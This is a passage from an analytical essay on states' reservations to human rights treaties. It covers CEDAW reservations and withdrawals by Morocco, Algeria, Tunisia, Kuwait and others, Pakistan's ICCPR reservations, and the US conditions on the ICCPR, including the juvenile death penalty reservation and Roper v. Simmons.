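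Read narrowly, the provision only requires equality between spouses, and Malta had no need for a reservation. But "means" could include abortion, and the CEDAW Committee has since moved partway towards the position Malta wanted to avoid. In 1999 it suggested that states could, where possible, remove punishments for women who have abortions, and in 2017 it described the criminalisation of abortion as a form of gender-based violence. The Committee's recommendations do not bind states, so Malta's caution was reasonable but not strictly necessary.

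These two reservations record a moral disagreement about abortion. Neither text contradicts the view that husbands and wives should have equal rights, and a government can hold that view and still believe that abortion is wrong. The reservations are also a poor measure of how many governments oppose abortion. El Salvador bans abortion in all circumstances, but its only reservation to CEDAW is to the clause on settling disputes.

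### Maternity leave and other costs

Australia told the UN in 1983 that it could not yet introduce paid maternity leave nationwide. It added that some women already had it, including most of those employed by the federal, New South Wales and Victorian governments. Australia was deferring the obligation, though when a rich country says it cannot afford something, that partly reflects its priorities. A national scheme of paid parental leave began in 2011, but Australia has not withdrawn the statement.

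In 2004 Micronesia used Australia's wording to defer both paid maternity leave and equal pay for work of comparable worth. Its claim that it cannot yet meet these obligations is more convincing than Australia's, because Micronesia is small and fairly poor.

Malta likewise reserved the right to keep family and property laws that discriminate against women until it had reformed them. It also kept tax rules that could treat a wife's income as her husband's, and benefit rules that presumed the husband was head of the household. Malta rewrote its family law in 1993 to make spouses equal, but the reservation is still in place. Because a deferral does not end automatically when the reason for it is gone, an old one is weak evidence of what a government now thinks or does.

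The older United Nations list also includes a reservation in which Australia refused to change a defence policy that excluded women from combat. That reservation is not in the current file, so Australia has revised its entry but kept the statement on maternity leave.

### Why some reservations drew more objections

Reservations that rest on Islamic law have generally drawn far more objections. The table gives minimum numbers of objecting governments because the current United Nations file, from which they are taken, sometimes prints only "same objection" without naming the state concerned.

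| Reserving state | Joined | Main ground given | Objecting governments (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1993 | Autonomy of communities | 1 |
| Singapore | 1995 | Autonomy of minorities | 1 |
| Niger | 1999 | Custom | 4 |
| North Korea | 2001 | None | 11 |
| Micronesia | 2004 | Custom and cost | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2004 | Islamic law | 12 |
| Oman | 2006 | Islamic law and national legislation | 20 |
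| Qatar | 2009 | Islamic law and national legislation | 16 |

Timing explains part of the difference. Few governments objected to anyone's reservations in the 1980s and early 1990s, when the United Kingdom, Spain and India joined, and many more objected later. But Micronesia and the United Arab Emirates joined only five weeks apart, so timing cannot explain the gap between them.

The scope of the reservations explains more. Governments that object to a reservation based on Islamic law usually complain that a general reference to religious law does not tell them what the state has accepted. Nobody could say that of Spain's exception for its crown. North Korea is a useful test because it cited no religion. It excluded the duty to change discriminatory laws and customs, along with equal rights over children's nationality, and drew about as many objections as Mauritania did for its general reservation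 in the same year. (North Korea withdrew both exclusions in 2015.)

Qatar exempted the hereditary transmission of power from CEDAW, alongside its reservations on family law and nationality. Ten of the sixteen governments that objected to Qatar's reservations left this exemption out of their objections, and Poland did so expressly. Six of the ten are republics, so they were not protecting thrones of their own. They seem to have thought a male line of rulers minor compared with the rights of every wife and mother in the country.

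A less flattering explanation is that the mostly European objectors overlook exceptions that resemble their own or come from friendly states. Some evidence supports this. Niger declared that the convention's clause on family education covers only public education, and Norway replied that it covers private education too. France had made almost the same declaration in 1983, so Norway's reply applies equally to France. Canada told Bahrain in 2016 that reservations to Articles 2 and 16 are impermissible whether their reasons are "national, traditional, religious or cultural". By that standard, Lesotho's and Israel's reservations are impermissible too. According to Freeman, the CEDAW Committee also treats any reservation to Article 16 as impermissible.

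Germany's early objection covered reservations by six states, including Brazil, Jamaica, South Korea and Mauritius. None of these four had relied on Islamic law, so hostility to Islam cannot fully explain the objections. Diplomatic convenience cannot fully explain them either, because European governments objected to reservations by Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates despite those states' oil and gas.

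India's declaration on marriage is the hardest case for the view that a reservation's scope determines whether other governments object to it. The declaration is nearly as open-ended as a general reference to Islamic law, because no other government can tell from it which unequal rules a community will keep. The Netherlands considered it a reservation incompatible with the convention's object and purpose, and every government that later objected to Oman could have used the same reasoning.

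## When states withdraw their reservations

A reservation records a government's position on the day it joined a treaty. Many governments have since withdrawn theirs. The notes to the United Nations file on CEDAW date these withdrawals and usually reproduce the old text, so a reader can compare them with changes in the country's laws at the time. Few governments explain a withdrawal as plainly as Ireland, which said it dropped two reservations in 1986 because it had passed new acts on nationality and domicile.

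The table lists the main withdrawals by six mainly Muslim states. It leaves out the clause on settling disputes.

| State | Year of notice | Withdrawn | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 2005 | Women's right to vote and stand (Article 7(a)) | Children's nationality (9(2)), guardianship (16(1)(f)) |
| Algeria | 2009, 2025 | Children's nationality (9(2)), choice of residence (15(4)) | General duty to end discrimination (2), marriage (16) |
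| Maldives | 2010, 2020 | Voting and office (7(a)), parts of Article 16 | Entry into marriage, rights within it and at divorce, parenthood, guardianship |
| Morocco | 2011 | Children's nationality (9(2)), marriage (16) | Declarations on Articles 2 and 15(4) |
| Tunisia | 2014 | Children's nationality (9(2)), residence (15(4)), parts of Article 16 | General declaration on the constitution |
| Mauritania | 2014 | General reservation to the whole treaty | Family benefits (13(a)), marriage (16) |

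These governments withdrew their reservations on voting, nationality and residence more readily than those on marriage. Morocco and Tunisia did withdraw reservations on marriage, but both kept a broad declaration that may still protect parts of their family law.

### Kuwait and Algeria changed the law first

When Kuwait joined CEDAW in 1994, only men could vote or stand for parliament, and it entered a reservation to Article 7(a) to keep women excluded. Austria, Belgium, Portugal and Denmark objected in 1996 and 1997, without visible effect. In May 2005 the Kuwaiti parliament gave women both rights by 35 votes to 23, and in December the government withdrew the reservation, which no longer had any exclusion to protect. The vote in parliament is the evidence of a change of mind. The withdrawal adds little to that evidence and does not record that 23 members voted against.

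Algeria took much longer to withdraw its reservation. It had reserved Article 15(4), on the right to choose where to live, to protect Article 37 of its Family Code. *Algeria Lifts CEDAW Reservation* (Bouagache, 2025) reports that a 2005 reform of the code made the reservation obsolete. Algeria lifted it by presidential decree in August 2025 and notified the UN on 4 November. For twenty years, anyone counting reservations would have listed Algeria as rejecting a woman's right to choose her home because of a rule it had already abandoned.

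Algeria's earlier withdrawal also followed a change in its law. In a United Nations report, the CEDAW Committee welcomed the end of the reservation on children's nationality and noted that Algeria had amended its nationality law in 2005, four years before the withdrawal. Algeria wrote in a reply to the Committee that certain reservations "may be withdrawn depending on changes in national legislation".

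Even an obsolete reservation can have defenders. Bouagache reports that the Movement of Society for Peace, an Algerian party with Islamist roots, called the 2025 decision "inconsistent with natural legislative principles". Algerian family law also still treats men and women unequally. The development magazine D+C reports that marriage contracts require a male guardian, and that judges have at times considered a wife's alleged "disobedience" in disputes over divorce, maintenance and custody. Algeria's reservations to Articles 2 and 16 still protect such rules.

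### Morocco from 1993 to 2011

Morocco joined CEDAW in June 1993 under King Hassan II. It entered a reservation to Article 9(2) because a Moroccan mother could pass on her nationality at birth only if the father was unknown, or if he was stateless and the child was born in Morocco.

Morocco's objection to Article 16 was more principled. It held that equal rights in entering and ending a marriage were incompatible with Islamic law, which gives husband and wife different duties that balance each other. The husband must provide a nuptial gift and support the family, while the wife keeps sole control of her own property and has no duty to support the household. Morocco argued that, for these reasons, a wife may divorce only by a judge's decision. The reservation is an unusually clear record of dissent because the government described a rival ideal of a fair marriage and argued for it.

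The pressure for reform came largely from inside Morocco. Women's groups had campaigned against the family law since the early 1990s, and in March 2000 supporters and opponents of a government plan for women's rights held rival marches in Rabat and Casablanca. King Mohammed VI, who had taken the throne in 1999, appointed a commission on the family law in 2001. In May 2003 Islamist suicide bombers killed 33 people in Casablanca, which politically weakened the Islamist opponents of reform. The king presented a new Family Code to parliament that October, citing the Quran to justify it, and it took effect in February 2004.

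Morocco's 2004 family code set the marriage age at eighteen for both sexes, ended the wife's duty to obey her husband and let adult women marry without a guardian. It also allowed a wife to get a divorce without proving her husband was at fault. In 2007 Morocco amended its nationality law so that mothers as well as fathers could pass on their nationality.

On 10 December 2008, the sixtieth anniversary of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the king announced that Morocco would withdraw its reservations to CEDAW because its new laws had made them obsolete. The UN did not receive the notice until 8 April 2011. By then the protests of the Arab Spring had reached Morocco, and a month earlier the king had promised a new constitution. A wish to appease the protesters or send a signal to foreign governments could explain why the notice went out that spring, but not the new laws, which were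 four and seven years old, or the decision announced in 2008.

Morocco withdrew its reservations to Articles 9(2) and 16 completely but kept its declarations on two other provisions. Under the first, it accepts Article 2 only where it does not conflict with Islamic law or the rules of succession to the throne. Morocco adds that certain provisions of the Code of Personal Status, which give women different rights from men, "may not be infringed upon or abrogated". Under the second, a woman's right to choose where she lives depends on Articles 34 and 36 of the same code. The Family Code replaced the Code of Personal Status in 2004, so Morocco is still citing articles it has repealed, one of which required wives to obey their husbands.

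The new law did not fully match Article 16 either. In 2011 a man could still take a second wife with a judge's permission, and fathers were normally the legal guardians of their children. Judges could also approve marriages of people under eighteen, and approved tens of thousands that year. In December 2024 the government announced plans to share guardianship between parents and to tighten the limits on polygamy and early marriage. It did not propose changing the rule that a daughter inherits half of a son's share.

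Morocco may now accept equality in marriage and be moving towards it slowly, or its declaration on Article 2 may now serve the same purpose as the old reservation. The declaration's wording supports the second explanation, since it describes the unequal rules as unalterable. But Morocco has changed several of those rules since 1993, so the wording is a poor guide to what its rulers are willing to change.

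### Withdrawals that came before the law

In October 2011, nine months after a revolution overthrew President Ben Ali, Tunisia's interim government decreed the withdrawal of the country's specific reservations to CEDAW. The UN received the notice in April 2014, after an Islamist-led government had taken office and stepped down. One of the reservations had protected inheritance rules that give a Tunisian daughter, like a Moroccan one, half a son's share.

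Tunisia's inheritance rules stayed in force. In 2018 President Beji Caid Essebsi, who had led the interim government in 2011, proposed making equal shares the default. Polls found that most Tunisians were opposed, and parliament never passed the bill. Tunisia now has no reservation on inheritance, although its law and most of its public still reject equal shares.

Tunisia also kept a general declaration that it will take no decision under CEDAW that conflicts with chapter I of its constitution. When Tunisia ratified in 1985, its constitution was that of 1959, which named Islam as the country's religion. Tunisia has since replaced its constitution twice, and chapter I of the 2022 version requires the state to work towards the aims of Islam. The declaration may therefore cover more than it did in 1985, although its wording has not changed. A state cannot normally widen a reservation after joining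 a treaty, but a reservation that refers to a domestic text can become broader when the state rewrites that text.

A state can be sincere in withdrawing a reservation before it changes the law in question. Turkey withdrew its reservations on family law in September 1999, while its civil code still made the husband head of the family, and replaced the code in 2002. It was seeking European Union membership when it withdrew the reservations and became an official candidate three months later. Luxembourg withdrew its reservation on succession to the throne in 2008, three years before it changed the succession rule.

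### Changes of wording

In July 2014 Mauritania limited its general reservation to CEDAW, which favoured Islamic law and its constitution, to Article 13(a), on family benefits, and Article 16. The change was smaller than it appears, because Article 16 was always where Islamic law was most likely to conflict with the convention. The main benefit is that a Mauritanian woman can now tell which provisions her government has not fully accepted. The change also left Mauritania without a reservation on children's nationality, although its law still treated mothers less favourably than fathers when the child was born abroad.

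Other governments do not always welcome greater precision. In 1999 the Maldives replaced a general reservation with specific ones on Articles 7(a) and 16. It made the first because its constitution allowed only a man to be president. Finland was pleased that the Maldives had specified its position but still disliked the content. Germany complained that the Maldives had made a new reservation "extending and reinforcing" the old one, long after the deadline. Germany's complaint seems mistaken, because the original reservation rejected any provision that would require a change to the Maldives' constitution or laws, and so already covered both points.

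France blocked a similar change by Malaysia in 1998. Malaysia had offered to explain, for instance, that its reservation on child marriage concerned a marriage age of sixteen for women and eighteen for men. France objected on the last day allowed, so the less informative text stayed in place.

The Maldives later made real withdrawals. In 2010 it withdrew its reservation to Article 7(a), two years after a new constitution opened the presidency to women. In February 2020, the same month a ban on marriage under eighteen took effect, it narrowed its reservation to Article 16 so that it covered only four subparagraphs.

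Bahrain's 2016 revision changed much less. Bahrain had originally accepted Article 2 "within the bounds of" Islamic law and reserved Article 16 insofar as it was incompatible with Islamic law. The new text commits Bahrain to implement both articles "without breaching the provisions of the Islamic Shariah". Although this wording is softer, anyone who relies on either article still has to ask whether Islamic law permits what it requires, so counting every revision as progress would overstate the change. The government told the UN that the changes were "editorial amendments", which is accurate for these two articles but less so for Article 15(4), which Bahrain had excluded outright and now accepts subject to Islamic law.

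### Pakistan's retreat

Pakistan ratified the ICCPR in June 2010 with reservations to nine articles. *Pakistan CCPR Reservations and Declarations* compiles the official texts, including the original wording. Pakistan would apply the articles on equality between the sexes, life, torture, religion and expression only where they were not "repugnant" to its constitution and "the Sharia laws". It put national law above three other articles and refused to recognise the Human Rights Committee's competence to review its reports.

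At least nine governments objected to Pakistan's reservations between 20 and 30 June 2011. Several said they could not tell what Pakistan had accepted, and that the Committee's reviews were an essential part of the treaty. On 23 June, exactly a year after ratification, *Pakistan's Reservations* (2011), by Amnesty International and the International Commission of Jurists, called for the withdrawal of "obstructive and legally impermissible reservations".

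On 20 September, three days before its first report to the Committee was due, Pakistan withdrew seven reservations and narrowed the two on Articles 3 and 25. The new wording appears in the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* record for that day. Pakistan applies Article 3, on equal rights for men and women, in line with its personal law and its law of evidence, under which the testimony of two women can replace that of one man in some financial matters. It accepts Article 25, on taking part in public life, subject to two clauses of its constitution that reserve the offices of president and prime minister for Muslims.

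Trade probably played a part. According to *Treaty Review Of The International Covenant On Civil And Political Rights*, an article on the Pakistani legal website Courting the Law, Pakistan withdrew most of its reservations after the European Union threatened to make it ineligible for GSP Plus, a scheme that lowers tariffs for countries that join certain treaties. A column in Pakistan's Daily Times also attributes the withdrawals to international pressure. The claim about the threat is second-hand, but it fits the EU's later conduct. In 2012 the EU adopted rules that exclude a country from the scheme if its reservations are incompatible with the object and purpose of those treaties, and Pakistan joined the scheme in 2014.

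Pakistan's government probably had not changed its moral views on torture, religion and free speech in fifteen months. It did not amend its constitution or its blasphemy laws to match the articles it now accepted. If it still disagreed with them, its disagreement was no longer on record. The two reservations it kept are better evidence of conviction, because it withdrew the rest. But these two are precise, and precise reservations provoke less criticism than sweeping ones, which may be the only reason Pakistan kept them.

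A concession made under pressure can still have effects later. Pakistan originally entered a reservation to Article 6 of the ICCPR, but in replies to the UN Human Rights Committee it cited a 2024 case on reducing a death sentence to life imprisonment in conformity with that article.

### How much pressure explains

In 2024, four political scientists published a statistical study of withdrawals of reservations to nine core human rights treaties, using data from 1966 to 2014. They counted each reserved paragraph separately. Only states that have made reservations can withdraw them, and these states may differ from those that have made none. The model therefore estimated first whether a state would reserve a paragraph, and then whether it would withdraw the reservation.

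The researchers measured pressure from other states by the number of objections to a reservation, and pressure from treaty bodies by whether the state was under review in the year it withdrew the reservation. They also allowed for other influences, including how democratic the state was and how demanding the treaty paragraph was for it.

Each objection after the first was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the probability of withdrawal, and the effect levelled off as objections accumulated. A review in progress was associated with a rise of about twelve points. The average reserved paragraph had drawn only 1.8 objections, so the effect of objections was usually small. On this estimate, even the objections of twenty governments to Oman's reservations to CEDAW would have raised the probability by less than twenty points.

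The researchers acknowledged that they could not observe private diplomacy and did not follow changes within countries over time. They also did not record whether a treaty body had recommended withdrawal. Their measure of review is hard to apply to reservations that were never withdrawn, because these have no year of withdrawal. If the researchers scored all of them as not under review, part of the twelve points comes from that scoring rather than from the treaty bodies.

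A more serious omission is law reform, which the study did not control for at the second stage. Kuwait, Algeria and Morocco all changed their laws before they withdrew their reservations. A government that has just reformed its family law may choose its next review as a convenient time to announce the withdrawal. The review would then affect the date of the withdrawal but not the decision to withdraw. The study is good evidence that pressure and withdrawal go together, but weaker evidence that pressure changes what governments believe.

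### Evidence of a change of mind

The order of events helps to separate moral change from pressure, but not conclusively, because foreign governments can press for a new law as well as for a withdrawal, as the EU did with Turkey. There is stronger evidence of moral change if reformers had to win a public argument at home, as they did in Kuwait and Morocco. A withdrawal is also less likely to be for show if the government loses support among its own voters by making it.

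Reputation-seeking is harder to detect because it can occur without an outside threat or demand. Morocco's king presumably wanted credit abroad, since he chose a human rights anniversary for his announcement, but he had already changed the law. A government can want to look good and also believe in the reform. If it wants only the credit, it would probably stop at the announcement and leave judges and officials to apply the old rules.

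Withdrawing a reservation does not show what a state's population thinks. To find that out, researchers would need to ask the same survey question before and after the withdrawal, such as whether sons and daughters should inherit equally. In Tunisia, for example, the government withdrew its reservation on inheritance while most Tunisians still agreed with the rule the reservation had protected.

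## The United States and the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights

When the United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before age eighteen. The Supreme Court ended the practice in 2005, but the United States has never withdrawn the reservation. Tunisia did the reverse on inheritance, withdrawing its reservation but keeping the rule that the reservation had protected.

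It was one of fifteen conditions. President Jimmy Carter signed the Covenant in October 1977 and sent it to the Senate the following year with a list of proposed conditions drawn up by government lawyers. According to Skelton, an attorney who wrote about the process soon afterwards, the Justice and State Departments wanted to avoid "constitutional, political and ideological obstacles to ratification".

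The Senate did not vote for more than a decade. In August 1991 President George H. W. Bush asked it to act, subject to certain conditions. *U.S. Ratification of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (2013), a post on the lawyer's blog dwkcommentaries, describes these conditions as substantially the same as Carter's. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *US Senate Report on Ratification of The International Covenant* (1992) recommended consent with five reservations, five understandings, four declarations and a proviso. The Senate agreed on 2 April 1992, and the United States ratified on 8 June.

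### The fifteen conditions

The five reservations appear in full in *Reservations and Declarations*.

- Article 20 requires states to ban war propaganda and incitement to hatred. The United States accepts no duty to restrict speech that its Constitution protects.
- Article 6(5) bans death sentences for crimes committed by people under eighteen. The United States reserves the right to impose them.
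- Article 7 bans torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. The United States accepts the ban on such treatment only as far as its own Constitution prohibits "cruel and unusual" treatment.
- Article 15(1) gives an offender the benefit of a lighter penalty if the law changes after the crime. American law generally applies the penalty in force at the time of the crime, so the United States rejected this clause.
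- Articles 10 and 14 require states to keep young defendants and prisoners apart from adults and to try them in a way that suits their age. The United States reserves the right to treat juveniles as adults in exceptional circumstances, and exempts people who volunteer for the armed forces before eighteen.

The United States entered its reservation to Article 7 mainly to avoid being bound by foreign interpretations of "inhuman or degrading treatment." In 1989 the European Court of Human Rights had ruled that Britain could not extradite Jens Soering, a murder suspect, to Virginia, because the years he might spend on death row would amount to such treatment. The Human Rights Committee had also suggested that corporal punishment and solitary confinement could breach Article 7. The Bush administration told the Senate that American courts had repeatedly upheld such practices.

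The other ten conditions are less well known.

| Type | Articles | What the United States stated |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 2, 4, 26 | The law may distinguish between groups if the distinction is at least rationally related to a legitimate governmental objective |
| Understanding | 9, 14 | Domestic law may set reasonable requirements for compensating victims of unlawful arrest or wrongful conviction |
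| Understanding | 10 | Prisons may sometimes hold accused people with convicted ones, and may aim to punish and deter as well as reform |
| Understanding | 14 | Defendants cannot always choose their lawyer, and an acquittal by one government does not prevent a trial by another |
| Understanding | Whole treaty | The federal government carries out what falls within its jurisdiction, and states and localities carry out the rest |
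| Declaration | 1–27 | These articles are not self-executing |
| Declaration | 5, 19 | States should avoid restricting rights even where the Covenant allows it |
| Declaration | 41 | The Human Rights Committee may hear complaints against the United States from other states |
| Declaration | 47 | Peoples may exercise their right to natural resources only in accordance with international law |
| Proviso | Whole treaty | The Covenant does not require or authorise anything that the US Constitution prohibits |

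Some of these conditions do not reduce anyone's rights. In the declaration on Articles 5 and 19, the United States calls for more freedom than the Covenant guarantees, and in the one on Article 41 it accepts more supervision. The understanding on repeated trials can help victims of official violence. In April 1992 a California jury acquitted four Los Angeles police officers of nearly all charges over the beating of Rodney King, and a year later a federal jury convicted two of them of violating his civil rights.

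The understanding on equality matters more, because it sets the test for what counts as discrimination. When the Human Rights Committee examined the first American report, its British member, Rosalyn Higgins, said that the Committee required a distinction to be reasonable, objective and related to a legitimate purpose under the Covenant. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary Record of the 1402nd Meeting* (1995), she hoped that the American test and the Committee's would amount to the same thing. Her Italian colleague Fausto Pocar asked whether the objective had to be legitimate under American law or under the Covenant. If American law decides which objectives are legitimate, the Covenant's article on equality adds nothing to that law. Finland and Sweden had already treated this understanding as a reservation and objected to it.

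The proviso repeats the sentence that had drawn most of the objections to the American ratification of the Genocide Convention. In 1992 the Senate included the proviso in its resolution approving the Covenant but kept it out of the document that the president sent to the UN, so other governments had no text to object to. A count based only on the statements in the UN's files therefore comes to fourteen conditions and omits the proviso, which is the broadest.

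### The Senate committee's reasons

The committee's general reason for ratifying was diplomatic. It called the Covenant one of the fundamental instruments for protecting human rights, and thought that staying out was inconsistent with the United States' "leading role" in the international struggle for those rights. Carter made the same point more bluntly in The Christian Science Monitor's *US Finally Ratifies Human Rights Covenant*, writing that ratification took the country off a list of pariahs that included China, Saudi Arabia and South Africa.

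The committee largely adopted the administration's position on the conditions. Its report acknowledged that American law fell short of the international standard in places, such as in allowing the juvenile death penalty. It accepted that the country might need to consider changing such laws, but expected any change to come through ordinary legislation. The committee thought American legislators, rather than a treaty, should settle the question, but it did not argue that a sixteen-year-old murderer deserves to die.

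The administration was equally frank about its reasons for the declaration on self-execution. It believed existing law generally complied with the Covenant, so it planned no new legislation, and it did not want the Covenant to give anyone a new right to sue.

### What the declaration does in court

Under the US Constitution, treaties are part of the supreme law of the land. *Treaties, Human Rights, and Conditional Consent* (Bradley and Goldsmith 2000) defines a self-executing treaty as one that American courts can enforce without further legislation. Such a treaty overrides state laws and earlier federal statutes that conflict with it. If a treaty is not self-executing, the United States still has obligations to the other parties, but American courts will not apply the treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out.

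In 1990 men working for the US Drug Enforcement Administration seized Humberto Álvarez Machaín, a Mexican doctor, in Mexico and took him to Texas to stand trial over the murder of an American agent. After his acquittal he sued, relying partly on the Covenant's ban on arbitrary arrest. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 2004. It said the Covenant created no duties that federal courts could enforce, because the Senate had consented to it on the understanding that it was not self-executing.

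People in his position cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee either, because the United States has not joined the protocol that allows individual complaints. The Covenant requires states to provide an effective remedy for violations, and the United States can point only to the remedies in its own law. Where that law is weaker than the Covenant, victims have nowhere to claim the stronger protection.

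P. N. Bhagwati, a former chief justice of India who sat on the Committee, asked why the declaration was necessary if American law already conformed to the Covenant. Bradley and Goldsmith answer that human rights treaties are often vague and touch almost every area of domestic life, so a self-executing Covenant would produce a great deal of litigation and leave the validity of many laws uncertain, even if most of the claims failed. This worry is reasonable, but the declaration also blocks the claims that would succeed. Congress could have dealt with the uncertainty by passing a statute that put selected articles into American law, but it has never done so.

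### Article 6(5) and the American states

Article 6(5) forbids the death sentence for crimes "committed by persons below eighteen years of age". This refers to the offender's age at the time of the crime, so a state cannot comply by waiting until the offender turns eighteen. The article also forbids the execution of pregnant women.

The United States accepted the ban on executing pregnant women, which Carter's draft had refused. It otherwise reserved the right, "subject to its Constitutional constraints", to impose capital punishment under "existing or future laws", including for crimes committed by people under eighteen. A U.S. state could therefore have reintroduced the juvenile death penalty after 1992 without putting the country in breach of the Covenant.

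In 1989 the American states were divided over the death penalty for juvenile offenders. Of the 37 states that had the penalty, 25 permitted it for seventeen-year-olds and 22 for sixteen-year-olds, while twelve set the minimum age at eighteen. In 1988 the Supreme Court had set aside the death sentence of an offender who was fifteen at the time of his crime, and four of the justices would have barred the penalty for everyone under sixteen. The next year, in *Stanford v. Kentucky*, the Court allowed it for offenders aged sixteen and seventeen. The Bush administration cited these decisions when it explained the reservation.

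The Constitution permitted the juvenile death penalty but did not require it, and the Supreme Court had held in 1796 that a treaty overrides conflicting state law. The federal government could therefore have accepted Article 6(5) and made the states comply. Bhagwati told the American delegation that the issue was whether any government was right to carry out such executions, not whether they were constitutional.

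### Objections from Europe and the Human Rights Committee

Eleven European governments objected to the reservation on Article 6(5): Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. All but Sweden did so within eight days of each other in the autumn of 1993, which suggests that they had consulted. Germany's objection, which the United Nations registered on 29 September, described Article 6 as "the minimum standard for the protection of the right to life".

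Ten of the eleven objecting states based their objections on the rule that a state cannot suspend Article 6 of the Covenant, even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. They argued that if war cannot justify an exception, a state should not be able to create one by reservation. This argument has force but is not conclusive, because the ban on suspension stops a government from abandoning the right to life under pressure, whereas the American reservation set aside one rule within the article, in advance and in public. The Human Rights Committee accepted in 1994 that a reservation to an article that cannot be suspended is not automatically prohibited, though the state has a heavy burden to justify it.

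Seven of the eleven governments also objected to the reservation on Article 7. Germany and Italy interpreted it as having no effect on American obligations, and Belgium and France did not mention it. None objected to the reservation on treating juveniles as adults or to the declaration on self-execution. The Netherlands stated that, in its view, the understandings and declarations changed nothing. European governments thus objected most strongly to the United States reserving the right to impose the death penalty, and hardly at all to the declaration that keeps the Covenant out of American courts.

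The Committee examined the United States in March 1995. Francis, one of its members, rejected the argument that many states already tried sixteen-year-olds as adults. He thought that pretending a child is an adult, and then applying the death penalty because of that pretence, was a poor basis for a reservation. David Kretzmer, the Israeli member, thought the philosophy behind the whole package was to comply with the Covenant as long as this required no change in federal or state law.

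The Committee took much the same view in its conclusions. It found the reservations to Articles 6(5) and 7 incompatible with the Covenant's object and purpose. It also regretted the extent of the package, which it believed was meant to ensure that the United States accepted only what was already US law.

Michael Domingues, whom Nevada had sentenced to death for two murders he committed at sixteen, argued in court that the reservation was invalid, that the United States was therefore bound by Article 6(5), and that his sentence was unlawful. He also had to challenge the declaration on self-execution. The Nevada Supreme Court rejected his claim in 1998, with two justices dissenting, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following year. Between the ratification of the Covenant and 2003, American states executed seventeen people for crimes they had committed as juveniles, and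 most of the executions took place in Texas.

### What the justices made of the treaty record

Christopher Simmons was seventeen when he and a younger friend broke into Shirley Crook's house in Missouri, tied her up and threw her from a railway bridge into a river, where she drowned. He had told his friends that they could "get away with it" because they were minors. A jury recommended the death penalty. In 2003 the Missouri Supreme Court set the sentence aside, and the state appealed.

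In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that executing people for crimes they committed under the age of eighteen is cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that juveniles are less to blame than adults because they are less mature, they are more open to pressure from others, and their characters are still forming. Under the Court's precedents, he also had to ask whether American society had turned against such executions.

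He counted thirty states that prohibited the juvenile death penalty, twelve with no death penalty at all and eighteen that exempted juveniles. In the other twenty, such executions were rare, and in the previous ten years only Oklahoma, Texas and Virginia had carried any out. Five states had abandoned the practice since 1989 and none had brought it back.

Missouri replied that the reservation to Article 6(5) showed there was no national consensus. Kennedy called the reservation "minimal evidence" because the Senate had approved it in 1992, before all five changes in state law, and because Congress had excluded juveniles when it expanded the federal death penalty in 1994.

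After dismissing the American reservation, Kennedy used the rest of the treaty record to confirm his conclusion. By then, every country except the United States and Somalia had joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which bans the execution of juvenile offenders in Article 37. Only seven other countries had executed juvenile offenders since 1990, and each had since abolished or publicly disavowed the practice, so Kennedy concluded that the United States was alone in still allowing it.

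Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Clarence Thomas, drew the opposite conclusion from the same treaties. The president and the Senate, who hold the constitutional power to make treaties, had refused to join one of them and had accepted the other only without this rule. In a passage quoted in a Washington Times opinion piece (2005), Scalia wrote that unless the Court had acquired the power to ratify treaties itself, "I cannot see how this evidence favors, rather than refutes" the majority's position. He thought the refusals suggested that Americans either had no consensus or had reached the opposite one. The date of the reservation did not matter to him because the reservation was still in force.

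He also disputed the count of states. He excluded those without any death penalty because they had never had to decide whether to exempt juveniles from it. That left 18 of 38 states with the exemption, fewer than half. *International Law and the Juvenile Death Penalty* (Opinio Juris, 2005) does not regret the end of the practice but likewise finds it odd to interpret the Constitution using treaties to which the United States had entered reservations on this point.

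Scalia was right that these treaties cannot show an American consensus against the juvenile death penalty, but the majority based its finding of a domestic consensus on state and federal law. It used the treaties as evidence of what the rest of the world thought. Scalia's inference from the standing reservation is weaker. As Algeria's obsolete reservation on residence showed, a government's failure to withdraw a reservation is weak evidence of its current view. The 1994 statute is better evidence, because Congress had to make a decision to pass it.

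Scalia's best point was that the majority had looked at whether American states actually carried out the executions their laws allowed, but took other governments at their word. Iran joined the ICCPR in 1975 without a reservation and was one of the seven countries that had supposedly given up executing juvenile offenders. Amnesty International counted at least 73 such executions there between 2005 and 2015. Someone reading only the reservations to Article 6(5) would have identified the United States as the dissenter in those years, even though it had stopped executing juvenile offenders and Iran was still doing so.

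The majority also overstated the agreement among parties to the children's convention when it wrote that none had entered a reservation to the ban on executing juvenile offenders. Malaysia had made all of Article 37, which contains the ban, subject to its constitution, laws and policies, and Iran and Saudi Arabia had general reservations in favour of Islamic law that could cover the ban.

According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Featured Supreme Court Opinions*, the ruling affected 72 juvenile offenders in twelve states.

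### A reservation without a practice

The reservation to Article 6(5) no longer permits anything, because it preserves a power only "subject to its Constitutional constraints", and since 2005 the Court has read the Constitution as prohibiting the use of that power. The reservation would matter again only if a later Court overruled *Roper*.

The Human Rights Committee welcomed the judgment in 2006 and again encouraged the United States to withdraw the reservation. In 2014 it asked the government to consider withdrawing all its reservations and declarations. The reservation was still in place at the Committee's latest review, in October 2023. Thailand, by comparison, withdrew a declaration on the same provision in 2012, some years after ending the death penalty for offenders under eighteen.

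The most likely explanation is that nobody in Washington would gain much by withdrawing the reservation. The Senate made it a condition of its consent, so a president who wanted to withdraw it would probably have to ask the Senate first, and would be putting political effort into a change with no practical effect. If the reservation remains because of inertia, it records only the position the United States held in 1992.

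### Does conditional consent amount to anything?

Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of international law at Columbia University, made the best-known criticism of the American package in *U.S. Ratification of Human Rights Conventions* (1995). He accepted that a government may refuse a duty that its constitution forbids it to carry out, but he objected that the United States also refused any duty that would require it to change its law or practice. Human rights treaties exist to hold countries to a common standard, and if every party reserved whatever its law did not already provide, ratification would change nothing. Henkin thought the United States was claiming the right to judge others under the Covenant, and a seat on its Committee, without accepting any burden.

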